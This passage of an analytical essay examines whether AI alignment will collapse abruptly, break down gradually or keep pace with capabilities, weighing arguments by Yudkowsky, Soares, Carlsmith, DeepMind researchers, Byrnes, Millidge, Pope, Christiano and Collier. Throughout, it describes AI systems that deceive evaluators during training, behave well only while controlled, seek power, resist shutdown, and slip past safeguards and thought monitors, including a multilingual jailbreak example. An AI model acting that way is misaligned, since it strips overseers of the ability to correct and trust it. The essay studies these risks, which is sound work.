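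Yudkowsky then argues that fast gains in capability "seem likely" and may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. He cites human evolution as a precedent. By his account, people were still roughly aligned with reproductive fitness when farming began, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability, and contraception and much other technology then arrived in one burst.

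His prediction depends heavily on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a lab has ten safeguards, and a leap in capabilities gives each a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one safeguard fails but only a one in ten billion chance that they all do. Suppose instead that all ten work only while the AI cannot tell a test from real use, and that the leap has a 10 percent chance of letting it tell the difference. The chance that at least one fails drops to 10 percent, which makes small failures that could serve as warnings rarer, but the chance that all ten fail rises to 10 percent.

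Yudkowsky gives reasons to suspect that safeguards share weaknesses, above all deception, but he does not show that every safeguard has the same one. For alignment to collapse abruptly, capabilities must also rise faster than people can respond, and the weakness must stay hidden until then. He explicitly limits his prediction to cases where the operators lack enough foresight.

Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid such a leap. They could raise an AI's capabilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and then give it riskier work. Its situation would then change while its intelligence stayed the same. Carlsmith quotes a reply from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. He finds this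 plausible but not inevitable. His plan would weaken the case for an abrupt failure if developers could keep the AI away from every dangerous opportunity, including ones they had not thought of.

### How exact an AI's motives must be

Even a total failure to give an AI the intended motives would lead to catastrophe only if the motives it had instead were dangerous. Carlsmith reconstructs the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as follows. Current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. Such an AI will most want a world that humans would consider worthless. A superintelligent AI could take over and get what it wants, so it will. He thinks an older assumption lies behind this argument, that an AI's motives have to be "exactly right" because extreme pursuit of slightly wrong values leads to a terrible outcome.

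Carlsmith accepts the assumption for one kind of AI, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, meaning a system that people trust to shape the entire future without correction. But nobody needs to build a sovereign first. Carlsmith would rather have AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and he argues that these can have quite strange motives and still be safe. Similarly, an image classifier that makes mistakes no human would make may still reliably recognize cats in photographs unlike those it was trained on.

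Carlsmith's main example compares two AIs. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior throughout training. Suppose that the first AI's honesty keeps it from seizing power. The second AI might also refrain, because honesty and schmonesty may still agree in the new situations that matter. Carlsmith thinks small differences between concepts matter less when an AI uses the concept to rule out actions than when it tries to maximize it. An AI that maximized schmonesty might do something very odd, but an AI that refused to do "schmishonest" things would only have to recognize them.

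Carlsmith also disputes the inference from wanting power to taking it. An AI with some use for power might still not seize it if it disliked the necessary means or feared failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have practically no downside for the AI. That may be true for a vastly superhuman system, but it is much less obvious for the intermediate systems that he hopes will help with alignment research.

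To close the gap, he says, defenders of the strong view would have to show that corrigibility is as fragile as they think value is. Slight differences in motive that made no difference to behavior in training and testing would have to lead, probably, to a catastrophic grab for power. He has not seen an argument for this, and he complains that the book too often shows only that an AI's motives will generalize imperfectly. This comes close to accusing the book of equivocation, since imperfect generalization is the lag claim, while the book's conclusion is extinction.

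Yudkowsky has a reply in a comment that Carlsmith quotes in a footnote. He explains that the book says little about the fragility of value because current technology is too crude to produce a near miss. He expects an AI to get parts of the goal roughly right in training and then to pursue something very different outside it. If so, his argument doesn't need the "exactly right" assumption, but he still has to show that the miss will be large, both in the AI's values and in its willingness to accept correction. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that good behavior so far would not settle the matter, because an AI that wanted only reward would behave well while it could not escape control, and nobody should be surprised if it stopped once it could.

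Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make behavior harder to predict, and that an AI that could destroy the world would have to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He is very worried about AIs that deceive their developers, and he calls relying on superhuman AIs with strange drives extremely dangerous. His objection is compatible with the breakdown claim and even with a collapse. It counts mainly against near-certainty, because "the motives are wrong" and "the AI tries to take over" are separate claims, each with its own probability.

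### The premise about people

Soares loses hope because so few people are working on the hard parts of alignment. He also thinks people will probably have to master general intelligence before they have had much time to work with it, but he says this technical difficulty alone would not make him lose hope.

This premise concerns whether anyone will find a solution in time. The other premises, including the attractor well and the instrumental incentives, concern what happens if nobody does. Near-certainty about the outcome requires both kinds of premise, and Soares could be right about how AI systems behave but wrong about what researchers will do.

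Soares's claim about the state of alignment research is also harder to check than it looks, because it depends on his judgment of which problems are the hard ones. In the post, he promises a review of current research proposals and says that nearly all of them assume the problem away or address something else. Someone who expected careful training and testing to be enough would look at the same field in 2022 and see many people working on what mattered. The research agenda, unlike the structure of intelligence, can also change within a few years. If many capable people made progress on the problems Soares had in mind, he would have reason to lower his probability of catastrophe without retracting anything he had said about how a sharp left turn works.

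## The case for a gradual gap, and for no gap at all

Many researchers who worry about misaligned AI have never defended the collapse claim, so they are not retreating when they defend a weaker one. Some expect alignment methods to fail bit by bit as AI systems improve. Others think alignment will carry over at least as well as capabilities do.

### DeepMind's consensus threat model

In November 2022, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team published a threat model they could agree on. They supposed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and asked how it had most likely happened. Their answer doesn't depend on how probable such a catastrophe is.

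The model starts with two faults in training. One is specification gaming, in which developers reward behavior they don't want. For example, an AI trained on human approval may learn to play down its mistakes. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which the rewards are right but the system learns a goal that makes it behave badly in new situations, as the CoinRun agent did. The team counts feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. An AI that behaves well only to hide its intentions produces those outputs too, so developers could give only good feedback and still get a system with the wrong goal. Either fault can produce a system that seeks power, because power would help it achieve almost any goal.

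A companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, summarizes the scenarios that the team compared. The scenario closest to the consensus is by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In it, a company uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, taking only basic precautions. Alex becomes good at planning, then learns that it is an AI in training and how its evaluators think. From then on, it can score better by deceiving them than by being honest. It behaves well while people are in control, and seeks power once the company has many copies of it working on science and technology and human control has weakened. Each of these steps could happen gradually with more training.

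Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, uses a scenario to explain why oversight would stop working. As long as evaluators can recognize cheating, such as an answer that is persuasive but wrong, they can train it away. Once a model can reason about its training, it can cheat in ways they miss, and the same training then rewards the cheating. This is the breakdown claim, and it doesn't require a jump in capabilities.

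Krakovna considers the sharp left turn a special case of the consensus model. Both require capabilities to generalize far and people to fail to intervene, but the consensus model doesn't require a sudden jump and needs only her weaker version of claim 2. It therefore combines the breakdown claim with a failure to repair the damage, without specifying a speed.

*Threat Model Literature Review* says Soares highlights a central problem but gives little explicit argument for his prediction beyond the comparison with human evolution. It also finds little evidence of sharp left turns in machine learning, where training tends to bring out capabilities gradually. Even grokking, which looks abrupt, may come from circuits that develop slowly inside the network. The review acknowledges that Soares would not have expected to see a sharp left turn yet.

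Google DeepMind has since built its safety plans on a similar view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Krakovna and Varma are among its co-authors. Progress could still be fast under this assumption. If AI systems took over AI research, ten years' worth of steps might fit into one year, but each new system would still resemble the one before.

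Shah and colleagues need this assumption because they plan to test their methods on each generation of models and correct them as they go. They write that if AI leapt in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. They agree with Soares that a great leap would be dangerous, but they don't expect one. They also don't expect every alignment method to hold, and their plan includes monitoring and access controls to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. They leave new risks from superintelligence for later work, so they aren't arguing that today's methods would keep working however capable AI becomes.

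People who hold this view can consider the danger serious without being nearly certain of disaster. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the chance that AI causes extinction over the next 15 years at around 10 percent. In a report on power-seeking AI, which the DeepMind team grouped with its own model, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six claims to get a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He thought this was slightly too low because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true.

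The DeepMind researchers don't meet the first condition for equivocation, because they don't assert the collapse claim. But someone who cited their work to defend Soares might be equivocating.

### Byrnes on AI that learns by itself

Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience and AI safety, also expects a gap, but for a different reason. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he argues that open-ended progress has three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating results so that new ideas build on old ones. Evolution does this with genetic variations, and science does it with theories. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data.

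Selection is the difficult ingredient for AI. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess without new data, but it had a built-in simulator that could always detect checkmate. In mathematics, an AI can check formal proofs with a program such as Lean. Nothing comparable exists for military strategy or running a business. In such fields, people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Discernment can improve with practice, even without an outside authority to check the answers.

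In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. They could spot a bad idea during a conversation but could not remove it from their permanent knowledge, as scientists do when they revise a textbook.

An AI with all three ingredients would keep discovering new options and new ways of thinking, so it would put itself in unfamiliar situations even if the world around it stayed the same. Its capabilities would carry over to those situations because experiments and contradictions expose false ideas in any field. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that nothing corrects goals in the same way.

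He illustrates the problem with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests them in the Africa of the time, makes some adjustments, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they have invented ice cream, video games and contraception, and they take drugs to change the appetites she gave them. They still have the drives she installed, but she could not have predicted in detail how they would act on them.

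The story supports a weaker conclusion than it might seem to. Other writers have pointed out that humans are not extinct, still have children and might one day colonize space, so Ev could be fairly pleased. Byrnes replies that her reaction depends on what she wanted, which he can make up as he likes, and insists only that she would be surprised. An AI that surprised its developer in this way might be harmless or catastrophic, and the story doesn't show how likely either outcome is. Ev also didn't supervise her creations, as developers can. Byrnes accepts that supervision would make a big difference, but he doubts that testing an AI before release could give high confidence in what it will want after years of learning.

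His argument supports the lag claim for AIs that learn autonomously, because the process that extends their skills also strains their motives. It also gives some support to the breakdown claim. People currently do much of the selecting and accumulating when they work with AI, so they can clarify what they want whenever something new turns up. They could no longer supervise it this way if the AI did everything itself and they couldn't follow what it was doing.

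This argument does not extend to the collapse claim. Byrnes would bet that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, and suggests it may take a couple of years. He expects people to waste that time, but this is a forecast about people, not AI. He leans towards pessimism but does not claim to be sure.

One reader of Byrnes's review took a sharp left turn to mean something getting out of control overnight, and argued that if each model is only 10 percent more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Byrnes answered that he was using the term for the start of open-ended autonomous learning, which need not be sudden. Alignment could still break down over many small steps. A method with a 97 percent chance of still working after each step would have less than an even chance of lasting through 25 steps, though developers would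 have more opportunities to notice it failing and replace it.

### Millidge: judging is easier than doing

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) reverses Soares's slogan. When developers train a model with human feedback, they often use a policy, which produces answers, and a reward model, which scores them. Millidge starts from a remark in a research paper that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. He argues that this happens because it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about.

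Some of his evidence comes from AI. A reward model is often just a small addition to a large language model, and it works well even though developers put little effort into training it. Language models' ethical judgments are also not obviously worse than people's, since the models learn from human writing, which is full of discussion of values. He also draws on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, where checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.

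Millidge also thinks uncertainty does less harm to judgment than to skill. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and avoid it, but caution won't get a bridge built if the AI isn't sure how to build one. Finally, he notes that young children know what they want, and know when things are going wrong for them, long before they can do much about it, and that adults find it far easier to criticize a government than to run a country well.

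A weakness of the examples from human life is that people judge by their own values. A toddler who wants all the cake reliably acts on that preference at every new party, but the parents wanted a child who shares. An AI could likewise apply its values consistently in new situations even if they aren't the values its developers intended. The comparison with proofs is similarly limited, because the rules of logic define exactly what counts as a correct proof, and nobody has written such rules for what people want.

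Millidge himself warns that a policy may find outcomes that the reward model wrongly scores highly, especially if it optimizes directly against a weaker reward model. A reward model that is accurate on average can still be a poor guide for a powerful optimizer. Suppose that it wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as excellent. Testing it on a few hundred random plans would probably reveal no such errors, but a policy that searched 100,000 plans for the highest score would come across about ten and might well choose one.

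He uses "alignment" to mean something like the ability to judge outcomes, and he concludes that AI systems are increasingly likely to be able to understand our values. Soares and Yudkowsky don't dispute that. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, which defends the lag claim directly, denies that the main obstacle is an AI confused about what its supervisors want. The post argues that neural networks' bias towards simple solutions helps intelligent behavior generalize more than it helps aligned behavior do so.

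Millidge admits that he does not fully understand how to instill values in a system whose behavior comes partly from trained habits rather than explicit planning. He is also open about using "alignment" in his own sense. But anyone who cited his title as evidence that an AI's good motives will last would be equivocating in the optimistic direction.

### Pope: the human leap is no precedent

Pope argues that humanity's leap in capabilities had a cause peculiar to evolution. The leap came when people began to pass on what they learned, not from a sudden improvement in brains. Before culture, nearly everything a person learned died with them. If a human brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge began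 to accumulate roughly 100,000 times as fast as it could through biological evolution.

AI developers don't waste learning on anything like that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of learners that they then delete. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last, so reusing the old work would not help much. If each model used four times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about a third as much as the newest.

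Pope also rejects the argument from condoms. Each generation learns afresh in its own surroundings, so people today were not trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one. Their behavior is therefore not a case of a trained system's goals failing in a new setting.

If Pope is right, evolution gives no reason to expect a jump. That doesn't make a jump unlikely, and Pope says fast progress is still possible. AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He thinks both routes would be less abrupt than the human leap and would allow experiments along the way.

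To argue that alignment would keep up, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as more efficient training and models that can look up documents. He expects some interference across the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance, but none that is catastrophic. For example, giving a model access to documents might upset the settings for training with human feedback, but ordinary engineering could fix this. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, because a new design may require new tools.

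These are predictions rather than measurements, though Pope urges researchers to test such pairs. The advances on his list are also modest compared with the one Soares has in mind. His concessions leave room for weaker claims than Soares's. For example, if a new design makes an old tool for inspecting networks useless, one alignment method has failed, even if researchers can soon replace it. Millidge denies the lag claim outright, whereas Pope rejects the case for a collapse and expects any gap to be small and manageable.

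Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope explains only part of the human leap. Culture transmits ideas, and language models can already take in human ideas on a vast scale. But people also select among ideas and build on the good ones, which Byrnes thinks AI has not yet done by itself. He also rejects the idea that an AI could advance only as fast as it gathered new data. Some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements, because they know which measurements to make and how to interpret them.

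### Whether the motive is already robust

Byrnes thinks that Millidge and Pope are right about an AI that robustly wants to be obedient, helpful or harmless. Such a motive could guide it even in matters beyond its abilities. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is firmly against making one. He objects that both optimists assume the AI will have such a robust motive. An AI's obedience may not survive repeated changes in its ideas and options.

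He reconciles the two slogans by applying them to different conditions. Alignment may generalize further than capabilities while people supervise an AI closely and can tell it what they want as new questions arise, but capabilities may generalize further once the AI learns by itself for long periods, since its motives then have to hold without that help. People who picture today's assistants and people who picture an autonomous AI scientist can therefore reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about either system.

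Pope's reason to expect good motives to last is that training an AI to do something in one situation makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. But an AI that learned by itself for years might end up in situations that were no longer similar. Pope acknowledges part of this problem when he says that AIs that refine their own training data could enter strange feedback loops and drift away from human values, though he considers the risk manageable.

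Millidge's main premise, that judging is easier than doing in most fields, may even help the other side. Pope has pointed out that an AI can improve by itself in a field only if it is better at judging its own work than at producing it. It can then generate many attempts and learn from the best. So if Millidge's premise is right, AI systems should find it easier to teach themselves new skills, which is the process that worries Byrnes.

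His reply identifies a missing premise but does not show that it is false. A commenter on his review noted that people still avoid pain and injury, as Ev intended, though the danger is now cars instead of lions. The commenter expected "don't kill humans" to be an equally strong priority in almost any AI, whatever other goals it developed. Byrnes considers it an open question whether obedience would survive autonomous learning, and says it may depend on how developers build the system.

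### Where the positions part

Suppose a lab trains an AI to accept correction and then lets it learn by itself for a year. Soares, the DeepMind team, Byrnes, Millidge and Pope would all expect it to understand what the lab wants. Millidge and Pope, unlike the others, expect that understanding, together with ordinary training, to keep the AI acting as the lab wants. Millidge expects the AI's grasp of human values to carry over more easily than its skills, and Pope expects engineers to be able to fix whatever goes wrong.

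The DeepMind team and Soares both think that alignment methods could fail during the year, but they disagree about what the lab would see. The team expects capabilities to rise in steps small enough for tests to reveal many of the failures while people can still respond. Soares expects the important failures to happen at the same time, in a system that is already too capable to correct. Byrnes, whose view falls between theirs, thinks the lab may have time to respond but doubts that its tests could reveal what the AI will eventually want. If researchers measured a gap between capabilities and alignment, it would be evidence against Millidge but would not decide between Soares and the DeepMind team, because both expect a gap.

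## Whether "could fail" is turned into "will fail"

Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares agree that advanced AI could kill everyone and object only to the pair's confidence that it will. Jakub Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. If Yudkowsky's arguments show only that alignment could fail, he has either overrated them or confused "could fail" with "will fail", and only the confusion would be equivocation.

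### "Hard" and "out of reach"

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he complains that Yudkowsky moves from pessimism about solving problems easily to pessimism about solving them at all. A commenter on the post accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the claim that alignment is hard and the claim that nobody can solve it in the time available. The commenter said he does the same with particular methods, treating one that doesn't obviously work as if it were doomed.

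Yudkowsky makes both claims. Most of his 43 points describe difficulties, but near the end he writes that the problems "are in fact out of reach" and calls ours a "non-surviving world".

He says he is not making a third, even stronger claim, that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the present to the decades when researchers built neural networks with sigmoids, a complicated and fragile component, before they discovered that a much simpler one worked better. He expects people to face their first dangerous AI with similarly complicated and fragile methods.

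This disclaimer doesn't answer the commenter, whose complaint was about what people can do in time. Yudkowsky says in the same passage that these are problems "we are not on course to solve in practice in time". He would consider the problem solved if anyone survived, and doesn't ask for proof or perfect alignment. He adds that if developers could make an AI "less than roughly certain to kill everybody", they could probably get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. He therefore expects either near-certain death or something close to safety, with little in between, and isn't defending a moderate risk when challenged and a near-certain one the rest of the time.

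The charge then depends on whether he argues separately for "out of reach". He does, in four ways:

- People get no second chance. The first time they run a system able to take over if it is misaligned, which he calls the "first critical try", a failure kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it.
- Time is short. He expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.
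- A weaker AI would not buy more time. He thinks no task is both safe to give to such an AI and powerful enough to stop other people from building a dangerous one.
- Researchers are not making progress. He believes that almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed.

Yudkowsky gives these reasons for the stronger claim, so he doesn't meet the second condition for equivocation. He may still be wrong, and Christiano thinks he is far too confident. Christiano argues that MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts shutdown is weak evidence that nobody can find one, because MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concludes that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, because society has put very little effort into it so far.

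Christiano also points out that an objection to one version of a method is not an objection to every version. Future researchers will choose the details, so a pessimist has to show that no choice of details would work. If researchers could try eight versions, each with an independent 15 percent chance of working, any given version would probably fail, but the chance that at least one works would be 73 percent.

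Yudkowsky tries to rule out whole families of methods at once. He divides all approaches to alignment into two kinds, building an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and building one that wants something else but accepts correction. He thinks the former is too complicated for a first attempt and the latter goes against how capable minds work. He also accuses optimists of an equivocation of their own, since someone who blurs the two approaches can answer objections to each by pointing to the other. If he is right that all versions of an approach share a flaw, their chances of success are not independent, and trying more of them helps much less.

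He also doubts that anyone could recognize the version that worked. He thinks the field cannot distinguish real progress from noise. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Kraus quotes it, puts this even more strongly: "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Christiano, like Millidge, thinks that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. The disagreement matters because a lab with one sound method among eight would be safe if it could recognize that method, but would have a one-in-eight chance if it had to pick at random.

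### Learning before the critical try

Christiano also makes a more specific charge of equivocation. He says Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they "can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures" before that try. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

*AGI Ruin* does not support this charge. Yudkowsky writes that people "can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". His conclusion requires only the intermediate claim that what they learn beforehand will not be enough.

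One way to support that claim is to count the things that have to go right. Suppose that alignment requires solutions to 20 separate problems, and that researchers have an 85 percent chance of solving each one before the critical try. If the chances are independent, researchers have only about a 4 percent chance of solving all 20. A long list of things that could go wrong can therefore be a good reason to predict that something will, without any confusion between "could" and "will". But the calculation works only if the problems are separate and leaving any one of them unsolved is fatal.

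Christiano disputes this for one group of problems. Yudkowsky warns that many problems will appear only after AI systems can deceive their developers. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the later problems, and if they don't, they lose whatever the later problems are. He concludes that the late appearance of these problems makes little difference to the overall chance of success.

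### "Might fail" and "will fail"

In a 2025 online discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that current techniques will necessarily fail, not that they might. She said she would have agreed if the title had been that there is an unacceptably high chance that we might all die. In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book, she had already objected to "the absolute certainty of AI doom", which she thinks is very hard to believe without a radical break in AI progress.

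The book's central sentence, as Kraus quotes it, is conditional. If anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like our present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Read narrowly, this is a claim about today's methods, so someone could accept it and still expect better methods to arrive in time.

A defender of the book who was debating Collier dismissed this narrow reading as a "motte argument". The defender wrote that the important question is whether alignment methods will be good enough when someone builds a superintelligence, which is much harder to predict than what a misaligned superintelligence would do. Collier agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares were not hiding behind the narrow reading, and credited them with trying to show that future techniques will be inadequate too.

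They do this partly by comparing alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. A fault in a probe may appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond, and a security system has to withstand an intelligent attacker. They conclude that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". They also argue that AI systems will not solve alignment for us, since a system able to do so by itself would be too dangerous to trust.

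Kraus finds these arguments shakier than they first appear. Analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent, and other analogies support the opposite conclusion. Nuclear weapons, for example, developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly from comparatively harmless chat assistants. He also finds it hard to rule out that near-future AI systems will be able to contribute useful alignment ideas while reliably not killing anyone.

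The authors assert the strong claim openly and argue for it, so they haven't equivocated. Collier's remaining objection is that their arguments don't justify their confidence. Kraus names three questions that he thinks the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. If all three answers have to be bad for everyone to die, someone who is 90 percent sure of each should be about 73 percent sure of the outcome. Someone would need to be about 99.8 percent sure of each to reach Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent.

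The same defender conceded that the book does not show that death is certain, and would be surprised if the book alone gave a reader Yudkowsky's level of confidence. The defender thought Collier was asking for a proof when the book offered only an argument. Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the outcome obvious unless we learn something surprising. Collier answered that they present it as inevitable.

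An outcome is obvious if the evidence for it is plain, and inevitable if nothing anyone does could prevent it. It may be obvious that a car with a sleeping driver is about to leave the road, but a passenger can still grab the wheel. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think extinction is inevitable, because they want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They think it is close to inevitable if someone builds one soon. Collier's word "necessarily" is also slightly stronger than the book's "will", since people often use "will" to mean only "very likely". But an argument that supports only "might" does not support a figure like 99.5 percent either. Collier cares whether the danger is certain or only possible because a possible danger calls for an analysis of risks, which could favor different policies.

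### What "by default" concedes

Defenders of the strong view often say that AI will kill everyone "by default". The qualifier can mean two things. Suppose an infection kills nine in ten untreated patients and one in ten treated ones. A doctor could say that patients die by default, meaning that they usually die if nobody treats them. But "by default" can also describe what will probably happen given the treatment patients are likely to get. In that sense, patients in a good hospital survive by default.

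In the first point of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains the phrase as "by default, barring intervention", which is the doctor's meaning. He means that events will not naturally unfold slowly enough for people to react easily. He thereby concedes that intervention could change the outcome, but not that anyone is likely to intervene successfully.

The phrase "by default" also leaves open what counts as intervention. AI companies already train their systems to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. If that training counts as intervention, "AI kills everyone by default" applies only to systems that nobody has tried to align, and no major company plans to build one. If the training is part of the default, the claim is much stronger, because it implies the companies' efforts will fail.

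Yudkowsky evidently holds the stronger view. He writes in his preamble that alignment is too difficult "using the techniques we actually have", so his claim covers developers who try to align their systems. He then argues that no better techniques are coming, because researchers are unproductive and nobody has a credible plan. Moving from "the untreated patient will die" to "the patient will die" would be equivocation without an argument that no treatment is coming. The charge would therefore be fair against someone who repeated only the "by default" sentence as a forecast, but not against Yudkowsky.

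Critics can misread "by default" as "inevitably". Collier summarizes MIRI's position as the view that extinction is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, then adds that "Our only hope is not to try." If "by default" means "barring intervention", the second statement doesn't follow from the first, because a technical solution would be another hope. It follows only if nobody will find such a solution in time, which Yudkowsky and Soares also claim.

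### Safeguards that have failed before

One of the book's defenders offered a different reason to expect failure. The defender argued that AI systems have repeatedly got around safeguards in ways that surprised their developers, and asked why developers would get it right this time. On this view, "will fail" is an ordinary prediction from experience.

In one of the book's examples, companies trained chatbots in English in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and users were still getting around the training in 2024 by asking in Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same problem with tools that monitor an AI's thoughts. An alarm that recognizes thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts might work in English and Spanish, then fail when the thinker starts to explain storms by electricity and air pressure.

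Collier found this argument more compelling than the one she saw in the book, but she pointed out that supervision has also worked well in many cases. She therefore saw the failures as a reason to be very careful, not proof that people will inevitably fail. She also thought that most of the failures did not show that alignment is technically difficult. Developers had fixed some, such as the hostile behavior of "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and others came from commercial incentives or a lack of effort. In her view, this suggests that people might cause a disaster through laziness or a desire for power, even if the technical problem is manageable.

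The defender insisted that the problem itself was hard, since many very capable people had worked on it for years. Collier replied that this conclusion also depends on the premise that future systems will require a far higher standard of success than any system has so far. She did not think the premise was unreasonable, but she thought past failures could not establish it.

Her first answer identifies a gap in the statistics. A simple way to estimate a probability from a track record is Laplace's rule of succession. If f out of n safeguards have failed, the chance that the next one fails is:

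(f + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if developers had tried ten safeguards and all ten had failed, the estimated chance that the next one would fail is 11/12, or 92 percent. If the same ten failures came from 40 safeguards, it would be 11/42, or 26 percent. A list of failures alone doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth. The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be a much harder test.

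The failures are good evidence for the breakdown claim but weaker evidence for a collapse. In every past case people survived, and in many they repaired the fault. To predict a catastrophe from this record, the defender also has to argue that a similar failure on the critical try would be too severe to repair.

Collier thinks the book itself relies on a different argument. In its fictional scenario, a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, and earlier successes at controlling AI have made the company complacent. Sable then escapes because "deep capabilities" eventually defeat "shallow tricks". Collier objects that this outcome follows from the choice of adjectives, since safeguards will of course lose if we call all of them shallow and every capability deep. She asks what a deep safeguard would look like and how anyone could recognize one.

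### Modest points in a drastic list

In 2026, a critic went back through *AGI Ruin* point by point and agreed with most of it, but objected that points 10 and 12 are true only in a weak sense and that Yudkowsky uses them to suggest something false. Point 10 is that alignment learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. Point 12 is that operating at a high level of intelligence is "a drastic shift in distribution", meaning the system faces situations very unlike those in its training.

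Like the DeepMind team, the critic expected developers to revise their methods with each new model. GPT-5.4 is harder to align than GPT-3, but methods designed for GPT-3 don't have to work on it. Christiano made the same objection in 2022, when he wrote that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one big transfer from low intelligence to high.

A system able to take over faces a situation that no earlier system faced, almost by definition, because only the new system has that option. This is easy to confuse with the further claim that the methods that aligned earlier systems will fail because the new situation is so different. Yudkowsky partly separates the two claims in point 12, where he writes that greater intelligence opens up "new external options", but only "probably" new ways of thinking inside the system.

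A commenter replied to the critic that short points like this one are foundations, not the whole case, and that Yudkowsky spells them out so that everyone has them in mind. Yudkowsky's wording supports this reply, because he expresses much more confidence in some points than in others.

| Point | His wording | What he applies it to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | "would need to" | Alignment carrying over from safe to dangerous conditions |
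| 12 | "may fail to show up" | Problems of high intelligence, in weaker systems |
| 13 | "will not naturally appear" | Many of the problems of superintelligence, in safe systems |
| 14 | "would break with near-certainty" | Patches that developers train in a toy setting, once inside a superintelligence |
| 15 | "seem likely, and may break" | Fast gains in capability, and the conditions alignment depends on |
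| 24 | "incredibly likely to break" | A trained willingness to accept correction, far outside its training |
| 38 | "are in fact out of reach" | The problems facing alignment researchers |

Points 10 and 12 state a requirement and a possibility, and Yudkowsky does not infer failure from either alone. He makes the stronger claims later and gives other reasons for them, including the comparison with arithmetic and the incentive to resist shutdown. The charge of equivocation therefore fails for these two points.

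Point 14 is a better target for the charge. Yudkowsky says there that a patch developers train in a simplified setting will almost certainly fail in a superintelligence, but this does not cover methods that developers revise with every new model. To conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, he must also claim that developers will have nothing better than such patches. He supports this claim about researchers mostly with his own judgment of the field.

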